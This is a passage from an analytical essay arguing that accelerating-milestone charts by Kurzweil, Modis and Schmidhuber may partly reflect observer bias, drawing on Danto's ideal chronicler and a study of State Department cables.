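Viewpoint also affects the oldest part of a milestone list, which covers events nobody remembers. Kurzweil's chart counts the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as steps in an accelerating process. *Is the Singularity Near?* quotes PZ Myers's objection to these entries, which is that the ancestors of cows were keeping pace with ours for most of the chart.

The objection is easy to check with rough dates. Biologists divide orders of animals into families, and families into genera. The table gives approximate ages, in millions of years, for the human and cow groups at each of these levels.

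| Level | Human line | Age | Cow line | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | Animals | 600 | Animals | 600 |
| Class | Mammals | 200 | Mammals | 200 |
| Order | Primates | 60 | Even-toed hoofed mammals | 55 |
| Family | Great apes | 15 | Cattle, antelopes, sheep and goats | 20 |
| Genus | *Homo* | 3 | *Bos* | 2 |

The gaps on the human line are 400, 140, 45 and 12 million years, and those on the cow line are 400, 145, 35 and 18 million. Both series shrink because a group can't be older than the larger group that contains it, and is usually much younger. If the groups leading to any living species are listed from broadest to narrowest, their dates will therefore tend to bunch up toward the present, even if the list ends in oak trees or honeybees.

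Compilers then strengthen the effect by dividing the history of their own lineage more finely. Tobias's list is an extreme case, with ten entries for 1.6 million years of human evolution, a level of detail few people would want for cattle over the same period.

Myers asked about the cows, "Were they on course to the Singularity? Are they still?" A forecaster who had charted the cow's ancestry three million years ago would have seen accelerating progress and might have expected something dramatic to follow, but cattle remained grazing animals. The shrinking gaps between milestones in the biological part of Kurzweil's chart are therefore poor evidence for what comes next.

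Compilers include the small primates of fifty million years ago because they know that those animals' descendants include humans. A defender could say that the chart is meant to follow whichever line of descent leads in intelligence or complexity, and that this turned out to be ours. That rule is reasonable for the last few million years, but it would have been hard to apply fifty million years ago, when nothing obvious marked out small primates as the line to follow.

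The objection doesn't apply to milestones in the shared ancestry of cows and humans, such as complex cells, multicellular life and the first mammals, because choosing the human line over the cow line doesn't affect those entries. It also doesn't explain the shrinking gaps between agriculture, writing, printing and the steam engine, since cows have no counterpart to these. Those gaps depend on the compiler's other choices and on any real acceleration.

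### Observers who find recent decades less eventful

Living in the present does not always make recent change look larger, since some people describe their own time as slow. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science born in 1956, argued in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, and less still than his grandparents. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, nuclear power, plastics, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics. During those years, he added, child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 per cent.

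For his own lifetime, Nordmann listed mainly the contraceptive pill and the growth of computing. He thought that little had come of the Moon landings, and that biotechnology and nanotechnology had not yet affected his life.

Several readers disagreed in comments under the article. One, TomC, said he had the same impression until he tried to write down what had changed people's lives since about 1957. His list has about a hundred entries, including personal computers, brain scans, container shipping, cash machines and the Internet. He thought people had forgotten how much had changed.

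Nordmann names about a dozen innovations in his grandmother's life and counts "most vaccines" as one, while TomC's list has separate entries for DVDs, Blu-ray discs and white dental fillings. It would therefore be naive to compare the number of entries and conclude that change had become eight times as fast. Another reader made a similar complaint about the article's accompanying timeline, which had a very large picture of a light bulb and a very small one of a personal computer.

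The comparison of lifetimes also has problems. The grandmother lived about 80 years, but Nordmann was only about 52 when he wrote. He also credits the computer to her generation, though most people began using one during his. Anyone who repeats the comparison now has eighteen more years to consider.

The figure for child mortality is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides up inventions, but later generations can't easily match the improvement. If 200 of every 1,000 children die and the rate falls by 80 per cent, 160 more survive. After another fall of 80 per cent, only 32 more survive, because 40 were still dying.

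Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) also doubted that the present was as eventful as Kurzweil's theory implied. It objected that his chart of major inventions stopped about 30 years before his book came out. When the writer extended the line to the previous month, it implied that equally important inventions should be arriving about a week apart, a pace nobody had noticed. This is a fair objection to treating the line as a law, but it is weak evidence of how fast things were changing in 2005. Kelly's point about the chart's axes applies here too, because extending the line to events only weeks old would give gaps of days in any year.

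Nordmann's view shows that people do not always favour the newest decades. It is much weaker evidence against a preference for living memory, because most of his grandmother's life fell within the hundred years before he wrote, and he knew her world through his own family. He was comparing the early twentieth century with the late twentieth, and most milestone lists would look almost the same whichever he preferred, because their steepest acceleration comes from comparing both with the distant past.

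## Judging importance before the consequences are known

The importance of an event depends partly on its consequences, and most consequences of recent events are still to come. Even a compiler with perfect records and no bias toward the present would therefore have trouble judging the last few decades of a list. In the equation for listed density, early judgement both adds undeserving entries (f) and misses deserving ones (s). These errors push the density in opposite directions, so showing that early judgement is poor doesn't prove that it makes recent history look crowded.

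### Danto's ideal chronicler

The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that no amount of information about the present would solve the problem. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything at the moment it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it all down at once. Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly like this:

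1. The chronicler's record of events up to the present is complete and accurate.
2. Historians often describe an event by referring to later ones. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is about something that happened in 1618, but it is true only because the fighting went on until 1648. Danto called such descriptions narrative sentences.
3. The chronicler could not have written that sentence in 1618, when nobody could know how long the war would last. The entry for that day would describe Protestant nobles throwing the emperor's officials out of a window in Prague.
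4. Historians need narrative sentences to state much of an event's significance.
5. So even a complete record of the present leaves out much of the significance of present events.

In the same way, the chronicler would have recorded Isaac Newton's birth as just another birth.

Predicting an event's consequences would take a chronicler a great deal of foresight. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, give the example of the storming of the Bastille in July 1789. To grasp its significance that day, an observer would have had to foresee both the French Revolution and the change in ideas about sovereignty that influenced later revolutions.

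Northcott adds that an observer may lack a necessary concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley without noticing the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them. The glacier was long gone, so the evidence was already complete, but neither man was thinking about glaciers. Waiting thirty years is enough to learn how long a war lasts, but nobody can say when someone will think of a missing concept.

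Many of the oldest entries on milestone lists became milestones only in retrospect. When a population of animals splits in two, biologists can't tell whether a new species is forming, because the groups may merge again or one may die out. Entries such as "first mammals" and "first primates" describe events that no observer could have picked out at the time. Some population that split off in the last century may turn out to have started an equally important group, but no list can include it yet, so in this respect the recent end of a list is bound to have fewer entries than it should.

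Northcott accepts Danto's argument but thinks it has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. That seems right for historians, who can wait, but less so for compilers who list an invention a year or two after it appears and then fit a curve to the list.

Danto's argument also doesn't show how often early judgements are wrong. Someone could accept it and still believe that contemporaries usually judge correctly. The Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, for example, seemed historic immediately and still do.

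### Two million cables

Risi and colleagues tried to measure how often contemporaries correctly guess what will later be considered important. They used 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its embassies and consulates from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, professional historians chose 1,723 of these cables, fewer than one in a thousand, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history of American foreign policy. The researchers treated the chosen cables as the historically important ones.

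No one had asked the diplomats to predict that verdict, so the researchers inferred their opinions by scoring each cable on 22 markings. A secret classification raised the score, as did the label "Cherokee", which meant that the president or secretary of state should see the cable. Labels for routine business lowered the score. Two historians who knew the period decided how much each marking should count.

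The researchers then flagged every cable above a certain score as historic and compared the flagged cables with the historians' selection. They measured the match with a statistic called F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cables that the historians selected) and recall (the share of the historians' selected cables that were flagged).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

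A perfect match gives an F1 score of 1. Flagging every cable would give perfect recall but very low precision, while flagging only one sure case would give perfect precision but very low recall. Both strategies would give a low F1 when selected cables are rare. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 for each mix of selected and unselected cables.

| Unselected cables for each selected one | F1 for contemporaries' ratings |
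|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 1,132 (the full set) | 0.05 |

The diplomats' judgement is the same in every row, but the task gets harder as selected cables become rarer. Suppose a rating flags 86 per cent of the selected cables and 14 per cent of the others. In a balanced sample, 86 per cent of the flagged cables were selected. The full set has 1,132 unselected cables for every selected one, so the rating produces about 158 false alarms per selected cable, and only about one flagged cable in 185 was selected. A stricter cut-off helps, but not enough to raise F1 above 0.05.

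This result is poor but far better than chance, since flagging every cable in the full set would give an F1 of about 0.002. Scientific American's *Automating History’s First Draft* (2019) describes the match between the ratings and the later selection as weak, because the highest-rated cables were only four percentage points more likely to be selected than the lowest-rated. But the average chance of selection was 0.09 per cent, so a four-point difference is about 45 times the average.

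To approximate Danto's chronicler, the researchers also trained a machine learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978. The model learned which features of the full text and markings went with selection. They tested it on cables from 1979, of which the historians had selected 168.

| Cables from 1979 | Contemporaries' ratings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged and selected | 17 | 27 |
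| Flagged but not selected | 753 | 173 |
| Selected but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
| F1, calculated from these counts | 0.036 | 0.147 |

The model did about four times as well as the contemporaries' ratings, mainly because it raised far fewer false alarms. It also had an advantage that Danto's chronicler lacks, because its training data included the selections that the historians made, decades later, from the 1973 to 1978 cables. Although the model had learned something about what future historians would care about, it still missed 141 of the 168 selected cables.

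False alarms were the main error in the contemporaries' ratings. Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he saw "a kind of narcissism of the present". Some of the false alarms may instead reflect the cables' sensitivity. The 25 highest-rated false alarms were almost all marked secret, and the top two reported on sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Diplomats classify a cable as secret because a leak would do harm, which can be true even if the subject will hardly matter in thirty years.

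Other cables looked trivial at the time. One of the selected cables that the model ranked lowest was part of a review of a State Department policy against hiring gay people. Its author filed it as an unclassified administrative matter. Historians now consider it part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. The model had little chance of finding it because no other selected cable from those years was like it.

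### How far cables can stand for milestones

Of the ten cables with the highest contemporary ratings, eight concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. The diplomats evidently knew that these events mattered. But the events produced many cables and historians needed only a few about each, so many of the rest count as false alarms.

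Risi and colleagues estimated how much this affected their model. They found that 83 of its 173 false alarms dealt with the same subjects as its correct choices. Counting those as correct would raise its F1 from 0.14 to 0.24. A similar allowance would presumably improve the diplomats' score. Compilers of milestone lists choose whole events, and only the very largest, so the figure of 0.05 probably understates how well milestones can be judged early.

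Other differences make the compilers' task harder. They have to choose from everything that happened, and their milestones should still seem important after centuries, whereas the historians made their selection within a few decades of the events. The historians' selection is also an imperfect standard because, as the sociologist Emily Erikson pointed out to Scientific American, it reflects the subjective judgement of a few people. If another team would have chosen different cables, some of the apparent errors are only disagreements between experts.

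The cables also provide little information about science and technology, which supply most of the recent entries on milestone lists. Some work in these fields is recognized late. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, but most biologists ignored them until 1900. Someone compiling a list in 1890 would have had no reason to include them.

### When early mistakes inflate recent density

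The results for 1979 show that the accuracy of early judgements does not determine their effect on density. The diplomats' ratings at the time flagged 770 cables as historic, 4.6 times the 168 that the historians selected. The trained model flagged 200, only 1.2 times the historians' total, although 173 of its choices were wrong. If the diplomats had been allowed exactly 168 choices, each false alarm would have displaced a cable that the historians selected, and the total would have been right even if every choice was wrong.

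The researchers, not diplomats, set the number of historic cables at 770 by choosing the cut-off with the best F1. The factor of 4.6 is therefore not an estimate of how much early judgement inflates milestone lists.

In the terms of the equation, early judgement makes a recent period look too dense only if undeserving entries outnumber the deserving ones that the compiler misses:

f > λr(1 − s)

Here λr is the number of deserving events in the record per century, and 1 − s is the share of them that the compiler leaves out. The condition holds easily for the 1979 cables, with 753 false alarms against 151 misses. Whether it holds for milestone lists depends on how later compilers revise them. The density of recent entries falls only if compilers drop more of them than they add. If they drop five and add five that nobody had noticed, the density stays the same.

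If a compiler allows a fixed number of entries for each century, early judgement can affect which events appear but not how many, whereas if only the total is fixed, an undeserving recent entry pushes out an older one. Modis and the biochemist Paul Boyer each fixed the total when they set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the history of the universe. Suppose a correct list of 25 has 22 old entries and 3 recent ones. Replacing two of the old entries with recent ones whose importance won't last changes the split to 20 and 5, which nearly doubles the ratio of recent to old entries.

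Dropping a few recent entries would remove little of the acceleration since the origin of life. But any claim about whether change is speeding up or slowing down now depends heavily on those entries.

### Modis's missing milestones

In his 2025 paper, Modis acknowledges that the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance on, largely determine his forecasts.

Modis's formula calculates the complexity a milestone adds from the gap between it and the next milestone, so it can't give a value for the newest one. In 2002 he could therefore calculate values for only 27 of his 28 milestones. The one without a value was the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

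He fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to those values. On the exponential curve, each gap is slightly less than half as long as the one before. On the logistic curve, the gaps shrink until about 1990 and then grow. Modis (2024) says in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that the two curves fit about equally well except at the last point, where the exponential curve is too high.

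That last point is the 45-year gap between Modis's 1950 entry for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy and his 1995 entry for the Internet. With the constants from the 2002 paper, the logistic curve gives 42 years for this gap and the exponential curve gives 29. But Kurzweil's list has an entry for the personal computer. If Modis had included one at 1977, the 45 years would have split into gaps of 27 and 18 years, which are closer to the exponential curve's 29 and 13 than to the logistic curve's 42 and 38. The evidence that change had peaked therefore depends heavily on Modis's judgement, made around 2000, that the personal computer did not deserve an entry of its own.

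The two curves lead to very different forecasts for the milestones after the Internet.

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis's 2002 paper put the first logistic milestone in 2038 because he counted the 38-year gap from 2000 instead of 1995. By his 2020 update, he had seen none of the first three exponential milestones. He suggested that the logistic milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* raises the number of missing milestones to five.

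This is good evidence against the exponential curve taken literally. The gaps between its milestones shrink so fast that they add up to only about 26 years, so it predicts infinitely many milestones by about 2021. Even if historians later decide that something important happened in 2012, they won't find a milestone every few days in 2020, as the curve predicts.

It is much weaker evidence for the logistic curve. That curve predicts no milestone between 1995 and 2033, and Modis supported it by observing that he had seen many small advances but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Danto thought even a perfectly informed observer could not safely make this kind of judgement. The forecast would be wrong if even one event from those years later turned out to be a milestone.

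In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), Modis himself added AI as the latest milestone. His 2025 and 2026 papers date it to 2023, ten years ahead of the logistic forecast. He dates milestones by when society began to feel their effects. A later compiler might prefer 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The choice changes the value of the Internet entry, because the gap after that entry ends at the date given to AI.

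| Date given to AI | Years after the Internet entry | Complexity of the Internet entry, in Modis's units |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17 | 0.059 |
| 2017 | 22 | 0.045 |
| 2023 (Modis's date) | 28 | 0.036 |
| 2033 (logistic forecast) | 38 | 0.026 |

The exponential curve predicted a gap of about 13 years, and the logistic curve predicted 38. The actual gap is closer to the logistic forecast with Modis's date, but closer to the exponential forecast with either of the earlier dates.

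Modis's estimate of AI's importance has also changed. In 2023 he expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet. In 2025 he expected it to add slightly more, and in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* he again forecasts that AI's impact will exceed the Internet's. No new milestone had given AI a measured value, so all three estimates come from extending the fitted curve.

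The gap after the Internet is 28 years. The 2025 paper gives two dates for the next milestone after AI, 2050 and 2052, from two versions of the same data. The formula will rank AI just above the Internet if the milestone comes in 2050, a gap of 27 years, and just below it if the milestone comes in 2052, a gap of 29 years. Modis's ranking of AI against the Internet therefore depends on a two-year difference in the date of an unknown event decades from now.

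In the 2025 paper, Modis argues that recent milestones are unlikely to have gone unnoticed. People recognized most milestones instantly, he writes, citing the Internet and AI, and they recognized the importance of nuclear energy before it arrived. But he can check only milestones that people have already recognized, and these can't show how many others remain unrecognized. It is also too early to use AI as an example of a correct judgement.

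Memory is also unreliable. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, describe hindsight bias as the common tendency to believe, wrongly, that one had guessed how events would unfold. A fair test would use what people wrote when each milestone was new, and include inventions they praised just as highly but later forgot.

Modis has himself had difficulty judging the importance of a recent candidate, Facebook. Someone told him that he should have listed it because it was as important as the Internet. In a 2012 book chapter, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. The latest entry on his 2025 list is "Artificial intelligence, big data, social media".

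### Where Kurzweil's chart stops

Kurzweil's chart of shrinking gaps avoids some of these problems by ending about 30 years before his book came out. In his 2005 post for Washington Monthly, the blogger Kevin Drum extended the chart's line and arrived at a major invention about once a week. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that computers would match human intelligence, and he found the trends in hardware and software hard to dispute. But he wrote that if major inventions were coming that often, the singularity should have been imminent instead of 40 years away.

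Kurzweil replied by email that Drum's extension was invalid because a chart with two logarithmic axes cannot be extended into the future. Equal steps along its time axis lead from 100 years ago to 10 years ago, to one year ago, and so on, without ever reaching today. He had meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. A forecast requires a linear time axis and reasons to think that the trend won't run into a limit. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) repeated the point after Kevin Kelly reprinted Drum's version, and called the extension "utterly invalid".

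Drum extended the line through thirty years that had already passed, and the chart's time axis had room for them. Kurzweil is right about the future, but his point doesn't apply to those years. If the chart shows that change accelerated in the past, it's reasonable to ask whether change kept accelerating in the most recent part of the past.

Part of the thirty years is missing because each point on the chart needs a later event to mark the end of its gap, as in Modis's formula. The last point is the personal computer, which was nearly 30 years old in 2005. Its fourteen-year gap ends with the World Wide Web, around 1990. The Web has no point of its own because Kurzweil had not named a successor.

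Drum could have made a more moderate objection. The gap between the personal computer and the Web was about half the personal computer's age in 2005. If that proportion had continued, the next milestones after the Web would have come around 1997, 2001 and 2003. Anyone in 2005 could easily see that world-changing inventions were not arriving every week, but it was much harder to say whether three had arrived since the Web, because their consequences would hardly have begun.

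That would have been a good reason to stop the chart early, and some compilers do set a cut-off date to allow for it, but Kurzweil gave a different one. Whatever the motive, stopping early means his chart provides no evidence about whether major inventions came faster between the 1990s and 2005.

His reply also limits what Modis's missing milestones can prove. They are evidence against the prediction that the gaps between milestones will keep halving, but Kurzweil had rejected that use of the chart by 2005 and based his forecast on other trends, such as the falling price of computing power.

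As an example of a chart that can be extended, Kurzweil offered one showing how long communication technologies took to reach mass use, from the telephone and television to the cell phone. Such a chart doesn't require anyone to guess which inventions will matter in a century, but it leaves out recent technologies that spread slowly. A chart drawn in 2005 could include a technology from 1990 that took seven years to reach mass use, but not one that needed forty, because that one would still have been spreading. The newest technologies on the chart would therefore have spread quickly even if the average speed of adoption had never changed.

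## The omega point as a possible effect of the observer's position in time

Schmidhuber's omega point, the date around 2040 at which the gaps between milestones would reach zero, may be an artifact of the observer's position in time. In that case, someone living at another date would find a different omega point. If people in 1525 or 1909 would also have seen history converging shortly ahead of them, the apparent convergence is poor evidence that anything special will happen around 2040.

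### Schmidhuber's list

Schmidhuber counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. His first entry is 512 lifetimes before 2040, and each later entry is half as far from 2040 as the one before. The calendar dates in the table follow from this rule.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
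| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, first civilizations |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines, germ theory |
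| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

He gives each date an error bar of "not much more than 10 percent", apparently of its distance from 2040. For 520 BC that means 256 years either way, so any event between 776 and 264 BC would fit. Those five centuries include the Buddha, Confucius, Athenian democracy and Alexander the Great. Together, the error bars cover about 29 per cent of a logarithmic timeline, so even an event chosen at random would have nearly a one-in-three chance of fitting one of the dates, and a compiler can choose from many events.

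Some entries still don't match their dates. The error bar around 1400 runs from 1336 to 1464, but the Mongol Empire was at its largest in the late thirteenth century and the Reformation began in 1517. The bow and arrow may be three times as old as the list implies, since archaeologists have found probable arrowheads in South Africa that are more than 60,000 years old.

Schmidhuber first derived the date of 2040 in 2003, from the history of computing alone. He started with Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator of 1623. About two centuries later, Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer, and about a century after that came Kurt Gödel's theory of computation and Konrad Zuse's working machines. The World Wide Web followed after another half-century, in 1990. If the gaps keep halving, the next ones last 25 years, 12.5 years and so on, adding up to 50 years and ending in 2040. In *The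 New AI*, he called this a naive guess "driven by wishful thinking". Three years later, he took 2040 as given and matched the long list, which covers 40,000 years of history, to it.

### Schmidhuber's reasons for doubt

One of the four warnings Schmidhuber attached to the 2006 list concerns his own motives. He was born in 1963 and would be 77 in 2040, so he might just live to see the omega point, and he admits that he would very much like to. This could lead him to notice patterns that fit his hopes and overlook others.

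He also objects to Kurzweil that contemporary historians may all share a bias. To show how history might have looked in another age, he imagines a historian in 1525 who looks back on the start of Western printing around 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first. If the gaps keep halving, the remaining ones add up to another 24 years, so history should converge in 1540.

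The example also shows how little three dates can establish. If each gap is a constant fraction of the one before, and the two known gaps are g₁ and g₂, the convergence comes

g₂² / (g₁ − g₂)

years after the last event. Gaps of 48 and 24 years give 24 more years. But many historians would date Western printing to the Gutenberg Bible of about 1455. With the Reformation in 1517, the gaps become 37 and 25 years, and the convergence moves from 1540 to about 1569.

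In his last warning, Schmidhuber suggests that people, and whole societies with their history books, give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length as they go back. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much memory as the period from four to eight lifetimes ago, although the second is twice as long. Important events would then always seem to become more frequent toward the present. He thinks this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets who believe that the end is near.

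Prophets have often based their predictions on something other than a list of accelerating events, though. Shortly before the imagined historian's time, astrologers predicted a great flood for February 1524 because several planets were due to meet in the constellation Pisces.

Schmidhuber's own list allows a rough check of the memory rule. He describes each of the four latest dated entries in about 30 words, even though the gap between entries shrinks from 320 years to 40, so equal space fits his treatment of the last three centuries well. But the entry for 1400 gets more than 70 words, and the three oldest entries get only six to nine each, which is even less space than the rule would give prehistory.

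He compares the rule to his "Speed Prior", which assigns probabilities to data according to how long a computer would need to produce them. All data that take more than n steps share a probability of about 1/n. The comparison is loose, because the rule gives the same amount of memory to each doubling of age, while a memory that followed the Speed Prior would give each one half as much as the last. With age in place of computing time, all events older than n years would share 1/n of the memory, so events between n and 2n years old would get 1/n − 1/2n, or 1/2n.

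### How a constant rate can appear to converge

The equal-memory rule is easy to state in terms of capture probability, the chance that a deserving event gets onto the list. Suppose that the true rate λ has never changed, and that the capture probability for an event of age a is k/a, where k is a constant. An event 2,000 years old is then half as likely to appear as one 1,000 years old. The listed density at age a is λk/a. The expected number of entries between any age A and twice that age is the integral of this density:

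∫ from A to 2A of (λk/a) da = λk ln 2

The answer does not depend on A, so the compiler can expect as many entries from 100 to 200 years ago as from 10,000 to 20,000 years ago.

For example, suppose ten deserving events occur per century and the list has one entry per doubling, which requires k to be about 14 years. The compiler then lists, on average, one of the ten deserving events from 100 to 200 years ago and one of the 1,000 from 10,000 to 20,000 years ago.

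The table shows what three observers would list if each had an entry at the ages of 640, 320, 160, 80 and 40 years.

| Age of entry | Observer in 1525 | Observer in 1900 | Observer in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 years | 885 | 1260 | 1366 |
| 320 years | 1205 | 1580 | 1686 |
| 160 years | 1365 | 1740 | 1846 |
| 80 years | 1445 | 1820 | 1926 |
| 40 years | 1485 | 1860 | 1966 |
| Apparent convergence | 1525 | 1900 | 2006 |

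All three would see the gaps halve, and each would calculate that history was converging in the year of writing. But the gaps could never reach zero. A capture probability can't be greater than one, so the formula stops working for events less than about 14 years old. A complete list of those events would show one every ten years.

Korotayev points out that Kurzweil calls this kind of pattern exponential, although an exponential curve never becomes infinite at a particular date. The gaps shrink exponentially from one entry to the next, but the number of entries per year becomes infinite at a fixed date, as in Korotayev's own curve. If the pattern is an artifact of perspective, the observer's position in time determines that date.

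But the derivation gives only averages, and real lists would be much less regular. If events occur and survive independently, a doubling of age that is expected to contain one entry will contain exactly one only 37 per cent of the time. The chance that ten doublings would each contain exactly one is about 1 in 22,000. So neither fading memory alone nor real acceleration with the usual irregularities is likely to have produced Schmidhuber's regular halving. A compiler who looks for something important near each date on a scale, as Sagan did with the seconds of his calendar, would easily produce it.

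### Why 2040 and not 2006?

The simple artifact makes history converge in the observer's present, which for Schmidhuber was 2006, but his date was 2040. This 34-year gap is at most weak evidence against the memory explanation, because an error bar of 10 per cent is wider than 34 years for anything more than 340 years before 2040. Only the last four dated entries, from 1720 on, can distinguish a convergence in 2040 from one in 2006.

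It is not difficult to draw up a list that converges in 2006 with the same halving and the same error bars.

| Years before 2006 | Dates within 10 per cent | Events that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 3600–2600 BC | Writing, first civilizations |
| 2,560 | 810–300 BC | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 1,280 | 598–854 | Rise of Islam, printing in China |
| 640 | 1302–1430 | Black Death, early Renaissance |
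| 320 | 1654–1718 | Newton's laws, Newcomen's steam engine |
| 160 | 1830–1862 | Railways, telegraph, theory of evolution |
| 80 | 1918–1934 | Quantum mechanics, penicillin |
| 40 | 1962–1970 | Moon landing, first large computer network |
| 20 | 1984–1988 | Reforms that led to the end of the Cold War |

Some of these choices are debatable, particularly the last, but so are some of Schmidhuber's. His list therefore gives little reason to place the omega point in 2040 rather than in the year he wrote it. A reader impressed by how well the events match his dates should be nearly as impressed by this list, which puts the omega point at the time his paper was in press.

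### A 512-fold difference in capture

The equal-memory rule has the right form to produce the pattern, but its effect must also be large enough. The gap between entries on Schmidhuber's list shrinks 512-fold, from 20,480 years between the first two to 40 years between the last two dated entries. If the true rate was constant and all the entries belong on the list, the capture probability must have been 512 times as high for 1960 to 2000 as for 38,900 to 18,400 BC.

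A factor of 512 is large but much easier to believe than the 11 million that Modis's list would require. If evidence of milestones were lost at the same rate as archaeological sites, that loss would account for a factor of about 40 to 60. Compilers' preferences would then have to account for a factor of roughly 10, which is well within the 5- to 32-fold preference for the last century that the student surveys suggested. These rates come from archaeological sites and students rather than from milestones and compilers, so the calculation doesn't estimate the actual bias, but it does suggest that bias alone could conceivably account for Schmidhuber's list.

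Real acceleration could also account for it. The world had about 4.4 billion people in 1980 but probably only a few million 30,000 years ago. If milestones arose in proportion to population, the true rate would have risen around a thousandfold. This is more than the list shows, so a supporter of acceleration could argue that the list understates the increase. The 512-fold test therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

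The exact figure also depends on where the list begins and ends. Including Schmidhuber's next entry, for 2020, would double the factor to 1,024 without any change in the evidence about the past.

Modis conceded in 2012, and repeated in 2025, that fading collective memory "by itself would suffice" to explain the exponential pattern in his milestones. He recalls that the book's editor objected vehemently to the passage. The evidence does not fully support his concession, because although fading memory can produce a pattern of that form, nobody has shown that it fades by a factor of millions.

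### Has the date moved?

If the omega point depends on the observer's position in time, it should move later as time passes. For comparison, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that forecasts of human-level AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever someone asks. Schmidhuber has been writing about his date since 2003, long enough for a similar drift to show.

*2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), a history of AI for a summit on the field's fiftieth anniversary, gave nearly the same list and the same date. Schmidhuber kept the warnings about his own wishes and about memory, but left out the historian of 1525 and referred readers to the earlier paper for a fuller discussion. In the abstract of an update to the 2006 paper, Schmidhuber (2012) wrote that the gaps seem to reach zero "within the next few decades", but still asked whether this impression comes from the way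 people allocate memory.

Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) describes what he calls "a beautiful pattern", which he found in 2014 and which goes back to the big bang. In this pattern, the time left before the omega point shrinks to a quarter at each step, from 13.8 billion years to 3.5 billion (the origin of life), 900 million (mobile, animal-like life), 220 million (mammals) and so on. The December 2025 revision of *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) keeps the pattern.

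| Year of writing | Omega point | Next step before it | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Around 2040 | 2015 | Guess based on wishful thinking |
| 2006 | 2040, or between 2030 and 2040 | 2015 or 2020 | All four |
| 2007 | Around 2040 | 2020 | Own wishes, memory |
| 2022 | "2040 or so" | 2030 | "A grain of salt", with a citation |
| 2025 | "2040 or so" | 2029 | "A grain of salt", with a citation |

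The predicted date of the omega point has hardly moved in 22 years. If the step 13 years before it comes in 2029 or 2030, the omega point would fall in 2042 or 2043, which is well within "or so". This counts against the simplest version of the memory explanation. If Schmidhuber had placed the convergence 34 years ahead each time, he would have named 2059 in 2025.

But these are not independent measurements, because he did not start afresh each time, and someone who has published a date many times is likely to keep it. A fixed date also fits the warning about his own wishes, because the year he can expect to live until doesn't move forward as time passes. The stable date therefore makes pure memory bias less likely, but it doesn't make real convergence much more likely.

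The dates given for the events leading up to the fixed date of 2040 have changed much more. The 2006 list puts agriculture 10,240 years before 2040 and the spread of modern humans 40,960 years before. The later list puts them about 13,000 and 50,000 years before. Schmidhuber says most error bars on the new list are below 10 per cent, but both intervals have grown by more than 20 per cent. He also writes that he tried thirds and fifths and that "only quarters seem to work", although halves had worked for him in 2006. Trying several ratios and keeping the best one makes a good fit less surprising.

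The switch to quarters also removed the dates that readers could by then have checked. The new scale has an entry around 1990 and the next in the late 2020s, with nothing for 2015 or 2020. The forecast of a radical change by 2015 was not obviously wrong, since deep learning took off around that time. Schmidhuber had expected the change to involve universal learning algorithms and programs that rewrite themselves once they have proved that the rewrite is an improvement, but it came from neural networks instead.

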